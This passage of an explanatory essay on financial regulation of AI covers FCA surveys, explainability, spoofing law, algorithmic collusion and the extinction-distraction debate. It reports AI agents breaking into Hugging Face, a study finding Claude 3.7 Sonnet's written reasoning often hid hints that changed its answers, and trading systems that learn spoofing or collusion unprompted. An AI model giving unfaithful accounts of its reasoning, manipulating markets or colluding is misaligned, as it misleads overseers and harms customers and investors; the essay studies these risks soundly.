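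Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The comparison needs care because both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed, according to the Legal 500 article. The 2024 survey covered only 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, so some of the 11-point rise may come from the change in which firms answered. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey and describe only those firms, not the whole sector.

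Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

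In these figures, software drafts and recommends while employees decide, so a supervisor sees little reason to reorganise the regulator's work around loss of control. But the survey covered only banks' and insurers' own systems. No survey of financial firms would have found the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they belonged to a developer.

Even for the models that banks use, much of the evidence is second-hand. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. For these highly material supplied systems, 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the reported relationships, according to Lewis Silkin. Regulators therefore learn about a few very influential models mainly from customers, who learn about them from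 the companies selling them.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

Parliament often questions regulators about customers who have lost money, but it is much harder to hold anyone to account for a disaster that may never happen. In December 2025 Rathi ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months", and said the FCA would step in over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". Under that approach, enforcement starts after something has gone wrong, though the FCA can choose to act sooner. In June, Rathi gave the example of Buy Now Pay Later credit, which took about six years to come within the regulatory perimeter, and said the FCA had intervened before then.

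The FCA relies on two existing sets of rules to hold firms responsible for their use of AI. One of them, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. The duty applies whether an employee or a program made the decision, so a firm can't excuse a bad result by blaming its software.

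The other is the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. If a lending model treats some customers unfairly, the FCA can ask the executive in charge what she did to prevent it. David Geale, who runs the FCA's work on payments and digital finance, told MPs that individuals were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*.

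The October examples show where these rules apply. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks appeared. Others assumed that their AI's output was clear and never tested whether different groups of customers understood it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the publication creates no new regulatory expectations, but treats it as a strong sign that AI is becoming a higher priority for supervisors. Even without new rules, the existing ones already bind every firm in the examples.

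American bank supervisors have worked in much the same way. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told banks to test the models they rely on, including those they buy from outside, and to have independent staff challenge them. The Federal Reserve put this duty on banks because it supervises them.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in its discussions with firms said the differences between British practice, SR 11-7 and the EU's AI Act raised their costs and slowed adoption. Despite these differences in detail, American bank supervisors and the FCA probably have the same reason for not discussing extinction.

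### The charge of "wait and see"

The Treasury Committee made the strongest official criticism of this approach in its January 2026 report. It said that the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury had taken a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. MPs had heard about opaque decisions in credit and insurance, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, and fraud. They had also heard that trading systems might all react to a shock in the same way and, in the worst case, cause a financial crisis. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not feel confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident.

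Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the Committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, which simulate a shock to see how firms would cope. By the end of 2026, it also wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, and the FCA to publish guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. So even the regulators' critics, whose worst case was a financial crisis, were asking for faster work within the existing remit.

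Firms have given mixed evidence about whether they need more guidance. Industry witnesses told MPs that unclear regulation was having a "chilling effect" on advanced uses of AI. But at the Bank's three roundtables in late 2025, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. Those participants were speaking to their own supervisor, with observers from the FCA and the Treasury present, and few firms would ask for more regulation in such a meeting.

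An FCA spokesperson first responded to the report by saying that the regulator had already done "extensive work", according to National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*. The formal replies followed on 16 April. The Treasury agreed with the Committee that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities, and acknowledged the risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* cites work the Bank had already published, including its 2023 principles for managing the risks of models.

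The FCA's October publication met the Committee's deadline for guidance but only partly answered the request. Its guidance on how much a senior manager has to understand describes managers who take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their area and seek expert help where they need it. This is close to what the regime already required. Executives still have to judge for themselves whether they must be able to explain a particular model.

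### How frontier AI reached the agenda

Financial regulators nevertheless now discuss frontier models regularly, mostly because of cyberattacks. After the joint warning of May 2026 about faster and cheaper attacks, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated in July that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased risks to financial stability. On 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about using such models to find weaknesses in their own systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) notes that this page, too, introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations.

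A larger change came in October, when Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, confirmed that the existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when an agent attempts an unauthorised payment and a spending limit stops it. Rusu said near-miss reporting for AI agents was becoming a priority for national security as well as for regulators.

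These reports would give the FCA evidence of control failures before a customer lost anything, which weakens the criticism that it responds only after harm has occurred. However, they would come from the firms it supervises, and the most worrying near-misses may happen inside AI companies.

Some of the language of AI safety has also reached financial regulation. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank committee that watches for threats to the whole financial system, spoke about "principal-agent misalignment", the danger that someone who acts for you pursues a different aim. Hall was discussing financial stability, and according to Legal 500 he considered misalignment an old problem, familiar from delegation between people, and did not call for new regulations.

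Rathi's speech of 1 December is the clearest sign that regulators can act on uncertain threats. He said that the financial sector was not ready for a cyber-driven crisis, and described a simulation in which many recovery plans failed because firms had designed them in isolation. He also warned against waiting for certainty before spending money on protection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*. His main example was quantum computers, which may break the encryption that banks depend on, although nobody knows when.

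This is close to Price's argument about extinction, and it comes from the head of a regulator that prefers evidence to speculation. The quantum threat is less speculative than extinction, since experts broadly agree on how a quantum computer would break today's encryption and mainly dispute when, whereas they dispute whether AI will escape human control at all. Still, the speech suggests that the FCA will prepare for a harm that has never happened if it would affect finance. The FCA's remit therefore explains its silence about extinction better than a general dislike of uncertain risks does.

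### Is the narrower focus right?

The Economist approved of regulators' priorities in an editorial headlined "Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good". One reason to agree, given in the Star Tribune column *How much regulation of AI is too much?*, is that lawmakers who regulate a speculative danger may choose the wrong target. Its example is digital audio tape, which the US Congress regulated extensively in 1992 to deal with digital piracy. Few consumers ever bought the tapes, and piracy later spread over the internet. The column also criticizes the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide on preparing computers for the year 2000, but that example is weaker because the repairs may be the reason so little went wrong.

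Regulators can also check whether a remedy for a present harm has worked, which nobody could do with a rule against extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said many people think the effort of writing rules for theoretical risks would be better spent on present dangers.

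This case is convincing for an authority like the FCA, which has expertise in finance, legal powers over financial firms and many customers to protect. A financial supervisor would probably write bad rules for AI training runs.

The argument is much less convincing as advice to a whole government. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that regulators should address both present and future risks. Even if every sector regulator did its job well, some risks would fall outside all of their remits. Suppose that banks, hospitals and power companies all came to depend on one model with a dangerous flaw. Each regulator would see its own firms' contracts and incident reports, but none would license the developer responsible for the flaw. Rathi conceded in June that there will be risks "that no one firm, regulator or sector can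 fully see", and proposed better information sharing as the remedy.

The Economist has since written about dangers that no longer look so theoretical. Its article *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes the newest models as extraordinarily good hackers and sees a need for better regulations. It observes that new rules often follow disasters, as when the US founded the Federal Reserve after the banking panic of 1907. It adds that AI has not yet caused a calamity but might.

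British regulators have begun to work together on the gaps between their remits. On 30 October the FCA and the authorities for competition, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on AI agents that shop, pay and negotiate for their users. They said that organisations are no less responsible for the agents they deploy because those agents act autonomously, and that they were working with the government to find gaps in the law. Their cooperation should help when an agent misuses someone's data while buying them a financial product. It would help much less with a model that was dangerous before deployment, because none of the four licenses the companies that build frontier models.

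## What are the explainability and market abuse problems, and can existing rules handle them?

Gaps between regulators' remits would matter less if the rules worked well within each remit. Two hard problems in finance test whether they do. A lender may not know why its model rejected an applicant, and a trading system may manipulate a market, or stop competing in it, without being told to. Existing law handles the first problem and most of the second fairly well, but it has no good answer yet to trading algorithms that learn not to compete with each other.

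### Who needs which explanation?

A rejected borrower wants to check that the lender used the right facts, to challenge the decision if it didn't, and to know what to change before applying again. A model validator, who checks a model independently of the people who built it, needs to know whether the method is sound and when it is likely to fail. A supervisor needs to judge whether the results are plausible, and whom to hold responsible if they are not.

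The Financial Stability Institute in Basel supports the world's financial supervisors. Its paper *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) calls the kind of explanation a borrower needs "local", because it concerns a single output. Validators and supervisors mostly need global explanations, which describe how the model behaves in general. Most existing requirements do not distinguish between these audiences.

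The paper also distinguishes explainability from interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can follow a model's inner workings. People can follow a small decision tree from branch to branch but not a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, so firms use separate methods to analyse the network's outputs afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so even complete documentation might not help much.

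### Sharing out a refusal

One of the most widely used methods comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. The same calculation can divide a model's prediction among its inputs, and the results are called Shapley values.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants out of 100 and approves anyone who reaches 60. A typical applicant scores 70. Ana has a low income, large debts and a short credit history, and she scores 42. On their own, her income lowers her score by 6 points, her debts by 12 and her short history by 4. The combination of low income and large debts lowers it by another 6.

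It isn't obvious whether to attribute those last 6 points to her income or her debts. Shapley's method starts with the typical applicant, swaps in Ana's characteristics one at a time, and records how the score changes at each step. Whichever of the two is swapped in second gets the extra penalty, so the method averages the changes over every possible order.

| Order of swapping | Income | Debts | History |
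|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, history | −6 | −18 | −4 |
| Income, history, debts | −6 | −18 | −4 |
| Debts, income, history | −12 | −12 | −4 |
| Debts, history, income | −12 | −12 | −4 |
| History, income, debts | −6 | −18 | −4 |
| History, debts, income | −12 | −12 | −4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−9** | **−15** | **−4** |

For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

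φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every possible set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ana's values and the others have typical values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

The lecture slides *lesson 06 model risk* (Osterrieder, 2025) list the properties that make the method attractive. The values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which for Ana is −28. Inputs that contribute equally get equal values, and an input that contributes nothing gets zero. In practice, software compares each applicant with many others instead of one typical person. It usually estimates the values, because even ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

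### Accurate about the model, useless to the applicant

Ana now knows that the Shapley calculation attributes 15 lost points to her debts. She adds 15 to her score of 42, gets 57, and wrongly concludes that paying off her debts wouldn't be enough to get the loan. With ordinary debts she would score 60 and get it, because the extra penalty for combining low income with large debts would disappear too. The calculation had attributed half of that penalty to her income.

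The values also depend on whom the lender compares Ana with. If it compares her with an applicant who only just passed, and who has the same low income and short history but ordinary debts, her debts account for all 18 missing points and her income for none. Both sets of numbers are correct, so a lender that wanted to play down the role of income could choose the second comparison. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook, describes such explanations as faithful in that they add up to the model's output, but only under particular assumptions about the inputs.

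A counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have altered the decision, would serve Ana better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling someone that the bank would have approved their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. The applicant can act on this, although the bank may have replaced the model by the time they have paid down the debt. A validator would learn much less from it, because checking whether the model treats recent immigrants fairly requires knowing how it handles short credit histories across thousands of applicants.

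Another popular method, LIME, makes small changes to one applicant's data and fits a simpler model to the results. Its explanations can vary greatly when the data changes slightly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that experts have no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also say that a firm could manipulate a complex model so that these methods produce plausible but misleading explanations.

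The FCA is wary of technical answers for similar reasons. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA used its October examples to criticise firms for giving consumers technical explanations they couldn't understand, and for explaining how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

### When a language model explains itself

A bank can ask a language model to explain a recommendation, but the explanation may not describe the calculation behind it. The model produces the explanation in the same way as its other text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends refusing a loan because of "irregular income". The applicant's postcode may have been the deciding factor, and the model may have given irregular income as the reason because refusal letters often do.

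In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answers to a set of questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but the test shows why a lender shouldn't treat a fluent explanation as evidence of how a model reached its decision.

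The bank can check more reliably by ignoring the stated reasons, changing only the postcode, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. It has to repeat this many times because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, a language model chooses its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

### What lenders must tell people

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind the CFPB's withdrawn circular, is still in force. Under its main regulation, a lender can't merely tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

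The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how that factor counted against the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may choose its reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, which are roughly the two comparisons that gave such different answers for Ana. A lender could therefore comply and still leave her with little idea of what to do.

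European law now goes further. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the rating, it said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested her credit was very good.

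The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on her case in February 2025. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex the system is. A formula wouldn't be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough for an ordinary person. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

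Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that in such cases a company must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. They rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" could matter most for AI. A neat approximation that is wrong about the model would not meet this standard, and a language model's account of its own reasons might not either. The judgment doesn't cover any of these methods, so national courts will have to decide how closely an approximation must match the model.

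The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In an earlier case from 2023, described in Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, a credit assessment company could have argued that the phone operator had made the decision.

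### Must a bank understand its model?

Most rules on banks' models, including SR 11-7, predate today's AI and don't mention explainability, but they set requirements for documentation and independent checks that an opaque model may not meet. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, applying these rules strictly would amount to banning the most advanced models. The rules also require closer checks on riskier models, and opaque models count as riskier, so, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, explainability matters most for the models that lack it.

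Authorities disagree about how strict to be with models that banks buy. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it, while American and Japanese supervisors let banks adapt their checks when they lack full information about a model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, as long as the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards. They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set an output floor, a minimum for the required capital whatever the model calculates. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want regulators to train their own staff to evaluate AI.

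The output floor is the most convincing of these ideas because it limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands it. It works because a supervisor cares about the total, but a rejected applicant has no equivalent protection. A model that is more accurate on average may still be wrong about her. The case for accepting opacity is therefore stronger for a bank's internal calculations than for its decisions about individual customers.

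Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Composing the future*, a November 2025 speech, the FCA's director of market oversight called a human in the loop "essential" (Holland, 2025). Three months later, in *Renaissance at market speed*, Rathi (2026) told heads of trading that people can't approve every decision at the speed of modern markets, and may not even understand why a system makes certain trades. By October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin, the FCA was warning that manual review can give firms a false sense of comfort. A reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without being able to question any of them adds little beyond a formal sign-off.

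### How spoofing works

Opacity causes another problem in the markets where Rathi's audience worked. Much of the law on market abuse depends on what a trader meant to do, a question that may have no good answer when the trader is a learning system.

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give other traders a false idea of supply or demand. Suppose a trader wants to sell 300 shares. The highest price any buyer is offering is £10.00, but she wants £10.02. She offers her shares at £10.02, then places an order to buy 9,000 shares at £9.99, though she doesn't want them.

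| Price | Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|---|
| £10.02 | | 400 from others, 300 from the trader |
| £10.00 | 400 from others | |
| £9.99 | 500 from others, 9,000 from the trader | |

The visible demand has jumped from 900 shares to 9,900. Her large order is unlikely to go through immediately, because anyone selling would first sell to the buyers at £10.00. Other traders see the demand, expect the price to rise and buy everything on offer at £10.02, including her 300 shares. She then cancels the large order. She has made an extra £6, and a computer could repeat the trick thousands of times a day.

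Cancelling an order is legal, and honest trading firms do it constantly as prices change. This case is different because she never wanted the 9,000 shares. But a learning system rewarded for profit could find that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them tends to be profitable. It would need no concept of deception, and its developers might never have thought of the tactic.

### Who is liable when nobody meant it?

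In American futures markets, spoofing is illegal only if it is intentional. Congress banned it in 2010 and defined it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the trade goes through. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban, explained in 2013 that recklessness isn't enough. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal case under the law. Coscia used software, but he had asked a programmer to build it for spoofing, and the programmer testified against him.

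If a system found the tactic by itself, prosecutors would have no such instructions to show a jury. They would have a better case if the firm noticed the pattern, understood it and kept the system running because it was profitable. The firm might therefore go unpunished under the spoofing ban for offences committed before it understood the pattern.

Britain and the EU focus more on the effect. Their market abuse rules cover orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. An authority doesn't have to prove intent, so the firm could be liable even if its engineers didn't expect what happened. British criminal law on market manipulation still requires proof of a guilty state of mind, so the same incident could lead to a large fine for the firm and no prosecution.

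Rules that judge trades by their effects risk punishing honest traders, because a genuine large order also moves the price, and the trader may cancel it when news breaks. The law therefore lets a firm defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm that can't explain why its system placed and cancelled 9,000 orders will struggle to show that its reasons were legitimate. Opacity could therefore hurt the firm's defence in a British investigation, even though it could help in an American spoofing trial.

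Regulators can also punish poor controls without proving any market abuse. Rathi gave the example of a Citigroup company that the FCA fined £27.7 million because its weak systems had let a trader sell $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The FCA could take the same approach to a firm that released a learning system without testing it for spoofing.

Effect-based bans, combined with duties to maintain good controls, deal well with a system that learns to spoof. An intent-based ban leaves a gap, which the US can partly fill with its rules on supervision by trading firms.

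### Can regulators see it happening?

Spoofing leaves evidence because exchanges record every order and cancellation. The FCA receives about 400 million order book messages a day, according to Holland, as well as more than 8 billion transaction reports a year. In 2024 it ran an event where firms tried out AI tools for detecting complex market abuse with fewer false alarms.

The FCA now plans to use AI agents itself. National Law Review (2026) describes a "market first responder" agent that will supervise around 9,000 smaller firms that report trades in wholesale markets. Rathi hopes it will help the regulator act faster on market abuse. Britain's competition authority has a tool that searches public-sector tenders for signs that bidders have secretly fixed their prices. The Mills Review warned that the FCA will have to set the thresholds for such monitoring carefully, or it could discourage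 firms from taking reasonable risks.

These tools work best when abuse produces an unusual pattern, such as a huge order that is repeatedly placed and cancelled, and are less suited to a harm that consists of trading a little less than usual.

### Collusion without an agreement

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built simulated markets to test whether trading algorithms could learn to stop competing. In the basic version, a new asset appears in each round, and two algorithms know what it is really worth. Other simulated investors trade at random or respond only to the price. A market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell, sees the total orders and sets the price.

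Each algorithm uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of a situation and an order size. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each round the algorithm updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (latest profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

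At first the algorithms choose many of their orders at random. As they learn, they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. They can't send each other messages, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

The paper's formulas imply that two traders in a perfect cartel earn 12.5% more than two who compete. Suppose an asset is worth more than its price, and buying pushes the price up in proportion. If the traders compete, each buys a third of the amount that would close the gap between price and value. A third of the gap remains, so each earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 in suitable units. If they form a cartel, each buys only a quarter, half the gap remains, and each earns 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. In one main experiment, with little random trading, the algorithms captured about three-quarters of this extra profit and earned about 10% more than competitors would.

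The algorithms reached this outcome in two different ways. When random trading was low, each algorithm traded cautiously as long as the last price suggested that the other had done the same. Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one algorithm to trade more heavily for a single round. It made more money in that round, but in the next round both traded heavily and made less, before gradually returning to caution. Human cartels deter cheating with the same kind of punishment. When the researchers withheld the last price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the algorithms relied on the price to keep trading cautiously.

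When random trading was high, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the algorithms earned more than competing traders would. Heavy orders sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck. The algorithm then gave them a low estimate and rarely tried them again, so the estimate stayed too low. Good luck didn't have a lasting effect, because the algorithm kept repeating orders that seemed profitable until their estimate fell to a realistic level. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which benefited them both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the first mechanism "artificial intelligence".

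Either way, other investors were worse off, because prices reflected less of the information the algorithms had and it became harder to trade without moving the price.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The main reason for doubt is how long the algorithms took to learn. Their strategies settled only after 20 million to 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during normal American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. The simulated market kept the same basic conditions throughout, but real markets would change many times over such periods.

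Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading algorithms in simulations before using them, so the learning needn't take place in a live market. This answers the objection about time, but their algorithms learned by playing against each other, and two rival hedge funds would normally train their systems separately. The experiments don't show that an algorithm that learned caution against one simulated opponent would remain cautious against an unfamiliar one.

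The simulated market was also very simple. Its two algorithms knew the true value of every asset exactly, and the extra profit shrank as more algorithms joined. But the results held up when the researchers varied many of the settings, and giving the algorithms more information about past trading made the first kind of collusion stronger. In July 2025 the paper was under revision for the *American Economic Review*, according to the website of Winston Dou, one of its three authors. The paper shows that this kind of collusion is possible, but doesn't estimate how common it is or will be in real markets.

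Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he counts 322 times, including variants, in Dou and colleagues' paper. He asks how anyone can have a secret agreement without an agreement. Much of this dispute is about language. Dou and colleagues define AI collusion as coordination that produces extra profit without agreement or communication, so both sides accept that the algorithms made no agreement. Brown's objection is stronger against the second mechanism, in which neither algorithm responds to the other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers wouldn't have called it collusion either.

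But if Brown is right about the word, the legal problem gets worse. Competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, and Dou and colleagues argue that this leaves AI collusion largely outside current law. Rules on market manipulation don't obviously help. An authority could argue that the resulting prices were artificial, but each firm has only placed smaller orders than it could have, and no rule requires investors to trade as heavily as their information justifies.

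Regulators could look for the first mechanism without a new law. Dou and colleagues found it by disturbing one algorithm and watching how the other responded. A supervisor that obtained copies of two firms' algorithms could run the same test in a simulation. Neither firm could run it alone, because it would need its competitor's software. Deciding what to do about a positive result would be harder, because a ban on learned restraint would have to specify how competitively an algorithm must behave.

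### How far does this resemble loss of control?

People who worry about losing control of AI will recognise parts of these cases. A firm gives a system a goal, the system reaches it in a way nobody planned, and the firm can't fully explain what happened. The learning system that discovers spoofing is a small version of the Midas problem, because its developers asked for profit and forgot to exclude dishonest profit. Such failures don't require great intelligence. Dou's algorithms only filled in a table of numbers, and half of their success came from a mistake.

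The comparison with Midas fits collusion less well, however. Unlike Midas, the owners of colluding algorithms would be delighted with what they got, which would come at other investors' expense. Aligning an AI system more closely with its owner would not help those investors and could make things worse. They need a regulator willing to act against the owner.

The algorithms in these experiments could also do nothing except choose between 15 order sizes. They could not copy themselves or detect that someone was about to switch them off. A firm that found its trading system spoofing could stop it within seconds, and a court could order compensation for most of the losses. The argument for existential risk depends on systems that could not be stopped this quickly and whose harm could not be compensated in this way.

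Trading agents that run on language models would have more freedom, because they can write programs, use other software and send messages. The groups of agents that the FCA worries about would run on language models. Their firms might still be able to shut them down easily, but a supervisor would have to check that, and current market abuse rules mostly concern a system's effect on the market.

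## Does attention to existential risk take attention away from present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to existential risk in the debate about AI leaves less attention for present harms. A supervisor faces the same kind of trade-off, since a month spent checking that firms can shut down their trading agents is a month not spent reviewing lenders' refusal letters. If the hypothesis is right, people who warn about extinction make it harder to deal with biased lending, even if they don't mean to.

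The claim that attention to existential risk takes attention away from present harms is about cause and effect, so testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours on AI in 2022, 8 of them on present harms. In 2023, after ChatGPT and the extinction statement, it spends 40 hours on AI, 20 of them on present harms. The share of time spent on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the hours spent on them have risen from 8 to 20. Neither change shows whether talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. If the committee would have spent 24 hours on present harms had nobody mentioned extinction, the talk reduced that time by 4 hours. If it would have spent only 12, the talk added 8.

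The hypothesis also comes in three versions, which need different evidence. The first is that people who read about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs. The second is that governments give existential risk time at summits and hearings that they would otherwise have given to present harms. The third is that funders and employers move money and staff from present harms to existential risk. One version can be true without the others. For example, a minister could leave bias off a summit's agenda even if the public cared about it as much as ever and regulators kept all their staff.

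### What the argument needs

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, including the *Nature* editorial of June 2023, and have seldom set it out in full. Swoboda and colleagues therefore reconstructed it. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
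- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

Another premise is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and frightened people. On the second and third effects, Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in other industries dominated policy debates long before AI executives did, and that AI companies show little sign of consistently talking about the future. On the fourth, they point to California, where the governor signed bills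 on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The Californian example shows which bills became law, but not how many hours legislators spent on the bill that failed or what they would otherwise have done with that time.

Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is always a fixed quantity, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning its training data, while someone worried about loss of control might expect that work to achieve little.

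Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction includes claims that critics don't need. They could drop the three claims about investors and companies, keep the one about politicians, and add only that politicians have limited time. This shorter argument would depend entirely on evidence about governments. Swoboda and colleagues' main reply to it is that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but as the committee example shows, attention can grow and still be lower than it would otherwise have been.

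### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The most carefully tested version of this claim is that attention to existential risk distracts the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

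Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms, or all about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

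In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each of several possible outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised afterwards that this probably combined two questions, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

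| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
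| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

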